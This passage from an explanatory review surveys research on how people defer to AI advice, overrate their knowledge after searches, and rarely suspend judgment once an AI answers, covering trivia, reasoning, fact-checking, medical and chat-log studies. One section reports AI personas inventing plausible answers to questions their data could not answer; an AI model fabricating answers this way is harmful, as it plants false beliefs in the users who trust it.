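Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to her and a wrong answer is worth −1. If the value of finding out, V, is 0, her threshold is 50%, as before. If V is 0.2, her threshold is 1.2 / 2, or 60%. If searching is tedious enough that V is −0.2, the threshold falls to 40%, and she will guess to avoid the search.

With Internet access, the Waterloo participants had to search every time they said "I don't know," so someone who only wanted to finish quickly would have said it less often. Instead, participants said it more often. Risko suggests that finding out the answer is rewarding, which would make V positive. The researchers also speculated that access makes it less acceptable to claim to know something and be wrong. That would increase L instead. Raising L from 1 to 1.5 also gives a threshold of 60%, so the results fit either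 explanation.

The contrast with the film experiments probably comes from the order of events. In the Waterloo experiment, people said "I don't know" before they got help, whereas in the film experiments they got help first and the researchers counted how often they still said "I don't know" afterwards. If Ferguson and her colleagues had asked for a final answer after each search, "I don't know" would probably have almost disappeared, because the answers to ordinary trivia questions are easy to find online.

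Requests for advice in the film experiments are roughly comparable to the Waterloo measure. In Study 3, people without stakes asked the AI for advice on 5.27 of the six questions, or 88%, while people without AI declined to answer only 32%. Many people who would have answered on their own must therefore have asked for help when they could. That fits the Waterloo finding that people rely less on their own knowledge when they can look something up. But asking the AI took only a click, and people may have wanted to check an answer they already had, so a request doesn't necessarily mean that they didn't know the answer.

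The studies differed in the accuracy of the answers as well as in order. The Waterloo participants searched the real Internet, where they would usually find the right answer, whereas the film participants got replies that were nearly all wrong. An experiment could isolate the effect of order by letting people with AI access say "I don't know" both before and after the reply. If order explains the contrast, they should say it more often than a group without AI before the reply, and less often than that group after it.

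### Confidence in one's own knowledge

Internet searches can also make people overestimate what they know. Fisher, Goddu and Keil ran nine experiments on this in 2015. People who had searched for explanations of some things rated their ability to explain unrelated things more highly, so the higher ratings did not simply reflect what they had learned from the searches. Fisher describes this as an illusion in which people mistake information on the Internet for their own knowledge.

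The researchers also tested whether reading a page without searching for it had the same effect. They told some participants to find a particular web page, such as one on *Scientific American*'s site, and showed others the text of the same page. Only those who searched gave inflated ratings. *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, concludes that searching, rather than access to outside information, produces the illusion.

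Later work complicates that conclusion. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) found the effect again in four experiments. In the last one, some participants did no searching but saw a list of search results, with a short preview of each page, before they read the explanations. They became as confident as people who had searched. Eliseev and Marsh think the previews make the explanations seem familiar, and people mistake this familiarity for knowledge. A conference poster, *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments* (Bittner and Storm, 2021), found no conclusive evidence that searching changes what people think they know. The four experiments are stronger evidence than the poster, but the poster is a reason not to assume that every search inflates confidence.

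Even if familiarity from previews explains the effect of Internet search, it can't easily explain the film results. The AI's replies came without a list of results to preview, and in Study 4 nobody had to search or click. The ratings also differed. Fisher and his colleagues asked people how well they could explain something themselves, while participants in the film experiment rated their confidence in the answer they had just given, which may partly reflect trust in the AI.

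PsyPost's *people attribute information they found online to their own memory* reports experiments in which Adrian Ward found that people credit themselves with knowing what they have just looked up. One reason he gives is that search engines are so quick and easy that searching feels like thinking. Hamilton and Qi tested whether speed matters using Google's featured snippets, the short answers that appear above the search results. People who saw a snippet immediately reported more confidence in their own knowledge than people who saw it after a delay or not at all.

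Marcoccia and colleagues argue that AI advice is riskier than search because a model gives one decisive answer, while a search may turn up conflicting sources that make people pause. That seems right for a page of ten links. It is less clear for a search snippet, which also gives a single answer and is close to the automatic advice in Study 4. It is even less clear now that search engines put AI summaries at the top of the page.

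Fisher and Oppenheimer (2021), in *Harder Than You Think*, studied outside help more broadly in eight experiments with 2,440 people. The tasks included recalling facts, remembering events and solving problems. People judged their own abilities more accurately when the help arrived after a delay, or when they had to choose to get it. Both conditions probably make it easier to notice that the help came from outside.

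This research suggests that advice people request should inflate their confidence less than advice that appears automatically. Participants in Study 2 had to request the advice, and they were still far more confident than accurate. Automatic advice might have made the overconfidence worse, but Study 4 collected no confidence ratings.

Marcoccia and colleagues connect these findings to transactive memory, in which people rely on a partner to remember things for them and can mistake the partner's knowledge for their own. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner applied the idea to the Internet in 2011. In one of their experiments, participants were slower to name the colour in which words like "Google" were printed after trying to answer hard questions. This suggests that the questions had made them think of computers, so the meaning of the words distracted them.

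Camerer and colleagues repeated that experiment as one of 21 in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science between 2010 and 2015* (2018) and did not find the effect. They repeated only one experiment from each paper, so they did not test Sparrow and her colleagues' better-known claim that people remember less of what they expect to be able to look up. The Waterloo result comes from a direct count of how often people said they didn't know, and neither claim is needed to explain it.

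### How far people move towards someone else's advice

Researchers who study human advisers usually ask people for an estimate, show them another person's estimate, and then ask for a final one. From these they calculate the person's weight on advice. Someone who guesses that a town has 40,000 inhabitants, hears 70,000 from an adviser and settles on 50,000 has moved a third of the way towards the advice, which gives a weight of one third.

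People typically move about a third of the way toward another person's opinion, a figure that Marcoccia and colleagues take from a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, because people give their own opinion more weight than an equally good opinion from someone else.

The cost of discounting depends on how good the adviser is. Suppose the two people are equally accurate on average and their errors are unrelated. If σ² is the average squared error of each person's estimate and w is the weight on advice, the average squared error of the final estimate is

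[(1 − w)² + w²]σ².

With no weight on the advice, the average squared error of the final estimate is σ². A weight of one half gives the lowest possible value, 0.50σ². A weight of one third gives 0.56σ², so people who move a third of the way still get most of the benefit. Giving the advice too little weight reduces accuracy much more when the adviser is better than they are. If the adviser's average squared error is only a quarter of theirs, a weight of one third gives 0.47σ², while a weight of 0.8 gives 0.20σ².

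Discounting advice protects people when the adviser is nearly always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore find it striking that their participants relied so heavily on the AI's replies, writing that participants "did the opposite" of what people normally do with advice.

The film experiments don't allow such a direct comparison because participants didn't give an initial answer. Someone who would have written "I don't know" about the turtle had no opinion to favour over the AI's. Judging by how often people without advice declined to answer in Study 4, participants probably had no opinion of their own for about a third of responses.

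The type of answer also matters. A person can move a third of the way from 40,000 to 70,000, but with colours and animals she must either keep her answer or change it. The nearest equivalent to the usual result, an average weight of one third on advice, would be that a third of people change their answers. Numerical answers may not be so different, since the same average could mean that everyone moves part of the way or that one person in three adopts the advice completely and the others ignore it.

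As a rough comparison, people without stakes in Study 4 answered 27.1% of the questions correctly without advice and 7.2% with it. People with advice therefore lost at least 73% of the correct answers they would have given on their own, far more than a third.

This gives some support to Marcoccia and colleagues' claim. But participants had never committed to these answers, whereas people in advice experiments commit to an answer before they hear from the adviser. The large loss could therefore come from this difference in order, from how little people knew about the films, or from something about AI.

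### The same answer from a person or an AI

Experiments that vary only the label on the advice come closer to isolating the effect of AI. Earlier findings on such labels conflict. Some studies found algorithm aversion, in which people rejected an algorithm's advice more often than a person's, even when the person was plainly worse at the task. Others found the reverse, algorithm appreciation, particularly for logical problems with measurable outcomes and for judgments under uncertainty. Film trivia has clear right answers, and most participants were unsure of them, so it seems more likely to produce appreciation than aversion.

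Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, varied whether the advice in a recruitment task was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. Participants read 16 two-page résumés for a job as head of quality management at a car company and decided whether each applicant was suitable. Half of the applicants met the criteria. Some participants got no advice. Others got advice from a "prescreening" that they believed was done by either Julia Schmid, a colleague who had recently joined the company, or AI-Hire, a recently installed program. The advice was right for three quarters of the résumés under both labels.

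The researchers ran this experiment first with 370 students and then with people who worked in personnel management. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Advice | Students | Personnel staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Labelled as a colleague's | 70.4% | 67.0% |
| Labelled as an AI's | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| Correct, either label | 72.7% | 71.4% |
| Incorrect, either label | 57.6% | 55.9% |

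The label made little difference. Students did 3 points better when they thought the advice came from a colleague, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for characteristics such as attitudes to AI. Personnel staff did 1 point worse under the colleague label. Whether the advice was right mattered much more. Compared with no advice, wrong advice made students do about 11 points worse and staff about 12. Among the students, the researchers found no sign that wrong advice was more harmful under one label than the other.

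Students were also more confident in their decisions when the advice carried the colleague's name, so the high confidence of film participants with AI advice might not depend on the advice coming from an AI either.

These results suggest that a person's wrong answers about films could have misled people about as much as the AI's did. They are weaker evidence about judgment suspension, because participants had to call every applicant suitable or unsuitable. Participants could also check the advice against the résumé, although the students had at most 45 seconds for each. A participant in the film study who didn't remember the turtle had nothing to check "grey" against, so beliefs about the adviser may matter more in that situation.

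### An experiment with three labels

Researchers could test whether AI reduces suspension more than other sources do by repeating Study 4 with new labels. Three groups would see the same stored replies, but one would be told they came from an AI system, another from a previous participant, and the third from a web search. A baseline group would see no reply.

If all three labels reduced suspension equally, it would mean that people stop saying "I don't know" when they are given any answer, whatever its source. A larger reduction with the AI label would be harder to interpret, because people might expect an AI to know more about films than a stranger does. Researchers could test this by telling some participants in every group that their source gets one in ten such questions right. If the AI label still reduced suspension more among these participants, expected accuracy would be a much less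 likely explanation.

The wording also has to be the same under each label. The stored replies are fluent and mostly unhedged, whereas a stranger might write "grey, I think". If the human advice sounded less certain, the phrasing could cause a difference between the groups. But participants may not believe that a stranger wrote a polished sentence about a capuchin monkey, so some groups should see only the answer, "grey" or "monkey", under each label. The human label could be true for many of these short answers, since some earlier participants have probably made the same mistakes as the AI.

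The experiment would not need to be much larger than the existing ones. Study 3 had roughly 210 people in each group, and the difference in suspension between its two groups with AI advice had a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. An experiment with groups of that size would probably detect a difference of 5 or 6 points between labels but could miss a smaller one. Without stakes, suspension with AI advice is already so low that another label could hardly reduce it further. Adding stakes would help, because suspension with both stakes and advice was 7% or 8% in Studies 3 and 4, so it could rise or fall.

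If a random half of each group also responded before seeing the advice, researchers could count how many people abandoned a first answer under each label. That would show whether people discount another participant's "grey" more than an AI's, which the usual figure of one third can't show.

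## Experiments on following wrong AI advice

Outside the film experiments, researchers have mostly studied deference by giving people wrong AI advice and counting how often they adopt it. Many of the tasks require everyone to answer. These experiments can't show whether AI advice makes people less willing to say "I don't know", but they help explain why it might, because someone who might have said so no longer does after copying the AI's answer. Some also include good advice that people wrongly reject. The film experiments could hardly have detected such rejections, since nearly all the AI's replies were wrong.

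### A reasoning test with an unreliable assistant

Steven Shaw's term "cognitive surrender" means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested for it with seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

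In the first experiment, 359 people took the test in a university laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the others could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to others. It gave a short explanation either way.

| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
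|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the assistant on just over half of the questions. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

The assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, and someone who was already about to write "10 cents" when the assistant gave that answer also counts as having followed it. The 79.8% is therefore not the share of answers that were wrong because of the assistant.

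The accuracy figures allow a rough correction. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all questions. If it affected only the 52.8% of questions on which people consulted the assistant, then on those questions it lowered accuracy by

14.3 / 0.528 = 27 points.

So for every 100 times that people consulted a wrong assistant, they adopted its answer about 80 times. They would have answered correctly without it in about 27 of those cases, but not in most of the other 53. In some of those 53, they might otherwise have said "I don't know", and the film experiments measured this change from "I don't know" to the assistant's answer.

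Participants typed their answers, so they could have written "I don't know", but Shaw and Nave don't count such responses separately in their main results. In their pooled analysis of three experiments, when people consulted a wrong assistant, they gave its answer 73.2% of the time and the right answer 19.7% of the time, so at most 7.1% of responses were "I don't know". There is no matching figure for people who worked alone, so this doesn't show that suspension fell.

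This test is also poorly suited to detecting such a fall, because people who worked alone probably had little inclination to say "I don't know" in the first place. They rated their confidence at 65 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for the film questions without advice or stakes.

Access to the assistant raised average confidence by 12 points, from 65 to 77. Because the assistant was right about half the time, access also raised accuracy by about 5 points, from 46% among people who worked alone to about 51%. In the film experiment that measured confidence, advice raised confidence but lowered accuracy.

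Deferring to the assistant was also more reasonable than the word "surrender" suggests. Someone who copied every answer would have got about half of them right, slightly more than the average person did alone. Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from matching answers, so someone who was convinced by the assistant's explanation counts the same as someone who copied the answer without reading anything.

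### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds for each question. In the third, with 450 people, some participants earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. The table shows how often people adopted the assistant's answer when they consulted it.

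| Experiment and condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Third, no money or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third, money and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

The last column measures how well people distinguished good advice from bad. Someone who followed all the advice would score zero, and most groups were not far above that. The time limit may have made people slightly worse at telling good advice from bad, but the change could be due to chance. Each person also had to answer one randomly chosen question without the assistant, and the time limit clearly lowered accuracy on that question, from 46.9% to 32.6%.

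Combining money and feedback made a much larger difference. People rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, up from 20%, and followed right advice slightly more often. Shaw and Nave conclude that the combination reduces cognitive surrender but doesn't eliminate it.

The accuracy figures complicate that conclusion. Without money or feedback, people answered 42.4% of questions correctly with no assistant and 30.7% with a wrong one, a loss of about 12 points. With money and feedback, they answered 64.2% and 45.5% correctly, a loss of about 19 points. The difference between the two losses could be chance, but there is no sign that wrong advice did less harm when people had money and feedback. Money and feedback made people much better at the questions in general, and someone who can work out that the ball costs 5 cents will reject "10 cents" more often, even if she is no warier of AI than before.

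Those people also gained nothing overall from the assistant. They got 63.3% of questions right with it and 64.2% without it. Because the assistant was right half the time, it was useful only to people who would otherwise do worse, such as those who had neither money nor feedback, who improved from 42.4% to 49.6%.

The third experiment always combined money with feedback, so we can't tell which one helped. Feedback seems likely to matter, because it quickly shows people that the assistant is often wrong. Some film participants had stakes, but apparently none had feedback. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, the money gave people a reason to think harder but not to say "I don't know", because wrong answers carried no penalty and people earned the most by answering every question, however unsure they were.

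An option to decline might not have helped much anyway. People in the third experiment rated their confidence after each answer, and their ratings were about the same whether the assistant was right or wrong. Someone equally sure of the assistant's good and bad answers would have had little reason to withhold the bad ones. Still, a ten-point rise in confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right.

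### Wrong advice on easy tasks

In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) ran four studies with 1,445 crowd-workers, who do small paid tasks online. Substantial percentages of them followed wrong AI recommendations on image-classification tasks that people could do perfectly without help, so they weren't doing it only because they didn't know the answer or found the question hard. An earlier conference version, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, had three studies with 1,085 workers, who followed wrong recommendations on between 8.8% and 26.5% of tasks.

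Liel and Zalmanson attribute part of this to social pressure. They based their method on classic conformity experiments, in which people agreed with a group that was plainly wrong. Workers who felt uncomfortable disagreeing with the AI followed it more, and this discomfort statistically accounted for some of the effect. This analysis can't establish that discomfort caused people to conform, because a worker who followed the AI out of haste might also report that disagreeing would have felt awkward.

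If social pressure is important, someone who sees a dog in a picture that the AI calls a cat could say "I don't know" to avoid both contradicting the AI and endorsing an obvious mistake. Liel and Zalmanson's main measure is how often workers followed the wrong recommendation, so it doesn't show whether workers would do this. The film participants could say "I don't know" and almost never did. But most of them probably had no firm view of their own, so they had less reason to feel torn.

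Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions would have a large effect in real life. This fits the modest effect of money in the film experiments. Low-stakes online tasks may therefore exaggerate how readily people would follow a wrong recommendation at work.

Older experiments disagree about whether people conform more to AI than to other people. Liel and Zalmanson (2020), in *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?*, found that misleading advice was highly persuasive when workers thought it came from an AI, more so than when they thought it came from a crowd. In the recruitment experiment by Cecil and colleagues, it made little difference whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a person. Hedrih (2023), in *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks*, described research in which people conformed more to AI when counting things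 and more to humans when interpreting images.

These findings could all be true if people follow whichever source they expect to be better at the task. A machine seems likely to be better at counting, but neither source is obviously better at judging a job applicant. People's expectations of AI have probably changed a good deal since 2020, so the older comparisons may not apply to current systems.

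### Questions that have no answer

In most of these experiments, a right answer exists and the person fails to give it. Kaate, Salminen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when there isn't one. In *You Always Get an Answer*, 54 people talked to AI personas, which are invented characters that a language model creates from survey data and that companies use to learn about their customers. Participants were given questions to ask, including one that the persona's data could not answer.

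The personas gave a plausible but incorrect answer to the unanswerable question 52% of the time, and users accepted the invented answer in 57% of those cases. Multiplying the two rates suggests that users ended up believing something false in about 30% of attempts to ask such a question. Users were also significantly more likely to answer the question wrongly when the persona had invented an answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, cite these findings as evidence that an invented answer can still shape people's judgments.

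This task is closer to judgment suspension than a reasoning test is, because a careful user should conclude that the question is still open. But the acceptance rate measures deference. Only a comparison with people who received no answer would show how many of those who accepted an invented answer would otherwise have left the question open. The sample was also small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

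The other 43% of invented answers did not convince users. Users had no correct answer to compare with the persona's, so some may have noticed that the persona was unlikely to know such a thing. Participants in the film experiment could also have reasoned that a chatbot might not know what a cartoon turtle looks like, but that requires some idea of where an AI system gets its information.

### Fact-checkers who rejected good advice

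*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) found that people can also give AI advice too little weight. In the first stage of the research, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 factual statements based on Wikipedia. They used a slider to rate how likely each statement was to be true, and a rating above 50% counted as "true". They could look things up, and each screen linked to a Google search.

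Participants saw each statement beside GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements with an estimate of 80% were true. They explained this to participants and tested their understanding. Participants saw the correct answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and more accurate ratings gave them a better chance of winning another $20.

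With calibrated estimates, researchers can detect under-response, or moving too little towards the AI's view. If the AI gives a statement an 81% chance of being true, a person who always answers "true" in such cases will be right 81% of the time. A person who is right less often would have done better to follow the AI. The last column gives the researchers' estimates of how well people did.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Right if people follow the AI | Right in practice |
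|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People added useful information of their own when the AI's estimate was uncertain, but they would have done better to agree with the AI when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%.

The losses in the table are only 2 or 3 points. Overall, people with AI estimates got 73.5% of statements right, almost exactly what the AI would have scored alone. Agarwal and colleagues predicted that people without any estimates would get 67.3% right, so the advice still helped. In a second stage, Agarwal and colleagues tested five ways of dividing the work between people and AI with new participants, and the results came within 1.6 points of their predictions.

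Rejecting advice hurts accuracy more when the model is better. The researchers estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

People can reject good advice because they trust the AI too little or because they trust themselves too much. Agarwal and colleagues found that their participants gave the AI about the right weight and their own evidence too much. A formula shows how this works. Convert the AI's estimate into odds, so that 80% becomes 4 to 1. Let E be the strength of the person's own evidence, where 2 means that it makes the statement twice as likely relative to the alternative, and ½ means the opposite. The person's final odds are

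(AI's odds) × Eᵇ,

where b is 1 for someone who weighs her own evidence correctly (provided it is independent of the AI's) and more than 1 for someone who overrates it.

Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, which is odds of 4, and a person finds evidence against it with a strength of ½. The correct odds are 4 × ½ = 2, or a 67% chance that the statement is true, so she should still agree with the AI. If her b is 3, she treats the strength of her evidence as ⅛ and gets 4 × ⅛ = ½, or a 33% chance. She therefore answers "false", even though she gave the AI's advice full weight.

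Participants' ratings were overconfident in this way. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they rated as certainly true were false. Overconfidence was greatest among people who said they had consulted no outside source.

People also made less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was 100% than when it was 50%, and their use of outside sources fell similarly. Some of this is sensible, because a calibrated estimate near 100% leaves little to discover. The researchers found that the reduced effort made people's own evidence only slightly less accurate.

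People checked less when the AI was confident, yet they relied on it too little. These findings are compatible because a person can see a confident estimate, skip the search, and then overrule the AI on a hunch. Studies therefore need to measure how much people check separately from how much they defer to the AI.

The fact-checking task had no "I don't know" option. The nearest equivalent was to leave the slider near 50%, and the payment rule gave undecided people a reason to do so. That still counted as an answer, so it isn't judgment suspension, but researchers could use the existing data to test whether AI advice reduces expressions of doubt. In the second stage, each participant judged eight statements with the AI's exact estimates and eight without them, so researchers could compare how often ratings fell between, say, 45% and 55% in each set. This comparison would be most useful for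 statements on which the AI was confident and wrong, because fewer ratings near 50% would mean that wrong advice had led people to give up their doubts.

### Why the results differ

A person can show both overreliance and under-response on the same set of questions. Suppose an AI system gets 90 out of 100 true-or-false questions right, and a person follows it on 77 of those 90 and on 8 of the 10 it gets wrong. She has followed 80% of the wrong advice, much like Shaw and Nave's participants, and has also rejected 13 correct answers. She gets 77 + 2 = 79 questions right, when she could have got 90 by always agreeing.

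An experiment that gave her only the ten wrong answers would find that she relies on AI too much, while one that compared her total score with the AI's would find that she relies on it too little. Both findings would be correct, so experiments reach different conclusions partly because researchers choose different advice to give and different standards to compare people with.

The formula for combining evidence suggests a further explanation. A person who knows nothing about a film has no evidence for or against the AI's answer, so E is 1, and raising it to any power leaves it at 1. Her final opinion then depends only on how far she trusts the AI, so she may copy "grey" even if she has a very high opinion of her own judgment in general. A fact-checker who has found a relevant web page does have evidence, which she can overrate.

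If this is right, people should follow wrong advice least where their own evidence is best. The results roughly fit this prediction. Liel and Zalmanson's workers could see the correct answer in the picture, and in the conference version they followed wrong advice on 9% to 27% of tasks. Shaw and Nave's participants, who had a tempting intuition and needed some effort to work out the answer, adopted most of the wrong answers they asked for. The film participants mostly had a faint memory or none, and their scores were close to what copying alone would produce. But these experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. A lack of evidence also can't explain why anyone followed the AI on pictures they could classify perfectly.

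It also matters whether people chose to see the advice. Shaw and Nave calculated how often people followed the assistant using only the questions on which they consulted it, and people probably consult an assistant when they are unsure or already inclined to trust it. In the first experiment, people took the assistant's wrong answer on about 42% of all questions for which wrong advice was available, including those on which they didn't consult it. Agarwal and colleagues showed the AI's estimate with every statement, including those on which people felt sure and would not have asked for it.

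The form of the advice is another plausible cause. A fact-checker who sees "57%" knows the AI is nearly undecided, while a participant in the film experiment who reads that Asenath's pet is a female capuchin monkey gets no hint of doubt. Fact-checkers were also told accurately how reliable the AI was, and could compare its advice with the correct answer after every statement. No experiment has varied all of these factors on the same questions, so it's unclear how much each one matters.

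In Shaw and Nave's pooled results, people who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt a wrong answer instead of correcting it. The odds were more than four times as high for someone one standard deviation above average in trust as for someone with average trust. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were less likely to adopt wrong answers.

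People who do well on intelligence tests also solve more reasoning problems by themselves, so they more often have a correct answer to compare with the assistant's wrong one. This may explain the intelligence result better than a general resistance to AI would. The same people wouldn't necessarily resist a wrong answer about a cartoon turtle, which they couldn't correct by reasoning. Trust seems more likely to matter across subjects, because a person without any evidence has little else to base a decision on.

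### Professionals and indeterminate results

Professional experience doesn't reliably protect people from wrong advice. In the recruitment experiment by Cecil and colleagues, wrong advice harmed the decisions of personnel staff about as much as those of students, and neither group could answer that the résumé didn't contain enough information to decide.

Agarwal and colleagues contrast their fact-checkers with the participants in a medical diagnosis experiment that Agarwal led in 2023. Those participants also gave too little weight to the AI's predictions, but mainly because they underestimated the AI's accuracy. On some cases, they were more accurate without seeing its prediction. An AI that is right more often than a person may therefore do little to improve that person's decisions, or even make some of them worse.

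Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study of colonoscopy at several medical centres as evidence that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI may become less able to make diagnoses without it. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could have contributed to the result. It also concerns what doctors can do after working with AI, rather than whether they accept wrong advice.

None of this shows whether AI makes professionals less willing to leave a question open. Doctors have formal ways to do so. A pathologist examining cells from a thyroid lump, for example, can report an indeterminate result instead of calling the lump benign or malignant. This is the closest professional equivalent of writing "I don't know". No clinical experiment appears to have measured whether AI advice changes how often doctors report such results. Studies that report only accuracy could easily miss a change,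 especially if they exclude indeterminate results or count them as errors.

The film experiments are a weak guide to what would happen with doctors. A participant who wrote "I don't know" about the turtle moved on to the next question, whereas an indeterminate medical result usually leads to more tests. A doctor who suspends judgment can therefore get more information, as people with Internet access could in the Waterloo experiment.

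Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs 1 and further testing costs c, and let p be the probability that the lump is malignant. Calling it benign has an expected cost of p. Calling it malignant has an expected cost of 1 − p. An indeterminate result costs c whatever the truth is, so it is the best choice when

c < p < 1 − c.

If testing is a tenth as bad as a mistake, the doctor should report an indeterminate result whenever her estimate p is between 10% and 90%. If good AI advice moves her estimate from 60% to 95%, she should commit to a diagnosis, which spares the patient another test. Fewer indeterminate results could therefore be what a hospital wants from an AI system.

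It could also do harm. Suppose AI advice leads doctors to give a definite diagnosis in ten cases that they would have left indeterminate. They save 10 × 0.1 = 1 in testing costs, so the change is worthwhile only if they get fewer than one of those ten diagnoses wrong. If they get three wrong, they have paid 3 to save 1. (Missing a cancer is usually worse than a false alarm, so a realistic version would use different costs for the two mistakes and a lower limit below 10%.)

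A trial could measure this by randomly assigning cases to doctors with or without AI advice, recording every indeterminate result, and using later tests to establish the true diagnosis. It would need enough cases that the AI gets wrong, which may be hard to find with a good system. On those cases, the trial could show whether doctors with AI advice report fewer indeterminate results and more wrong diagnoses than doctors without it. If they did, the result would match the film experiments, but among people who have both the training and a strong reason to admit doubt.

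## Surveys and records of everyday use

Outside the laboratory, people choose their own questions and decide when to consult an AI system. Surveys, chat logs and browsing histories give some idea of what they do after consulting one. Most of this evidence concerns how carefully people check AI answers and how much they hand over to the AI. Much less of it concerns how often they leave a question open.

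### What workers report about their own thinking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people on Prolific who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each participant described three tasks they had done with it, where possible one each for creating something, finding information and getting advice. The researchers kept 936 of these examples.

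Participants reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. They also rated how AI had changed the effort they put into six mental activities, such as recalling facts or judging quality, on a five-point scale from "much less effort" to "much more effort". They reported less effort in 55% to 79% of cases, depending on the activity, with the lowest figure for judging quality.

Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in doing the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the result. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking, which would lower a 60% chance to about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in doing the task themselves was associated with 30% higher odds, and each extra point of confidence in evaluating the result with 36% higher odds.

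Reported effort followed a similar pattern. People with more confidence in the AI said it saved them more effort on five of the six activities, while people with more confidence in themselves reported putting more effort into applying and evaluating the AI's output.

None of this shows that confidence in AI makes people think less. Suppose a worker asks ChatGPT to correct the spelling in an email, and later to draft a contract. She trusts it with the spelling and barely checks the result, because the task is easy and unimportant. She trusts it less with the contract and reads every line. Her answers would show the same correlation even if her confidence had no effect on how hard she thought. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not establish causation.

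Another weakness is that participants relied on memory to compare working with and without AI. They were all regular users, and the researchers found that some confused putting less effort into the task with putting less effort into critical thinking. Surveys of this sort also can't detect deference by people who accepted an answer without noticing that there was anything to question, because those people have nothing to report.

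The survey didn't measure whether people would have left a question open without AI, but some participants came close to addressing this in their written comments. Fifty-eight described difficulty inspecting the AI's output, for example because they knew too little about the subject. They were in much the same position as a film participant who has never seen the turtle. Some people who doubted their own ability accepted the output by default. Others had options that the film participants mostly lacked or didn't use. In the survey, 114 participants described checking the AI against outside sources, and one who wrote marketing copy left the checking to another part of the team.

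A survey could ask about suspension more directly. Participants could describe a question they had put to an AI system, then say whether they already had an answer in mind and what they would have told a colleague if the system had been down, with "that I didn't know" as one option. The replies would at least concern people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they would be guesses about something that never happened, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages.

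### Conversations in which people hand over a judgment

Chat logs don't depend on anyone's memory. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the chat service of the AI company Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They looked for three risks: that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs about reality, that the user might hand over moral judgments, and that the user might hand over personal decisions or actions, such as what to write to a partner.

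A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with no bearing on these risks, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as having none, mild, moderate or severe levels of each risk. On the scale for moral judgments, occasionally asking for the AI's opinion is mild, regularly using the AI to decide what is right or wrong is moderate, and systematically leaving moral judgment to it is severe.

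Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two kinds each appeared in between 0.01% and 0.1%. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but less than 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level. That standard is lenient on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe cases. The figure is therefore weak evidence about severe cases unless the test set contained plenty of them. The first filter also wrongly removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have passed, which would make the published rates slightly too low.

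The ratings describe a risk of harm, but the researchers also searched for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user returning to say that she regretted sending a message the AI had written. They found signs of harm involving actions in 0.018% of conversations and false beliefs in 0.048%, but none involving moral judgments. They treat these figures as lower bounds, since people who regret taking advice rarely tell the chatbot. They also say that deference is not harmful in itself.

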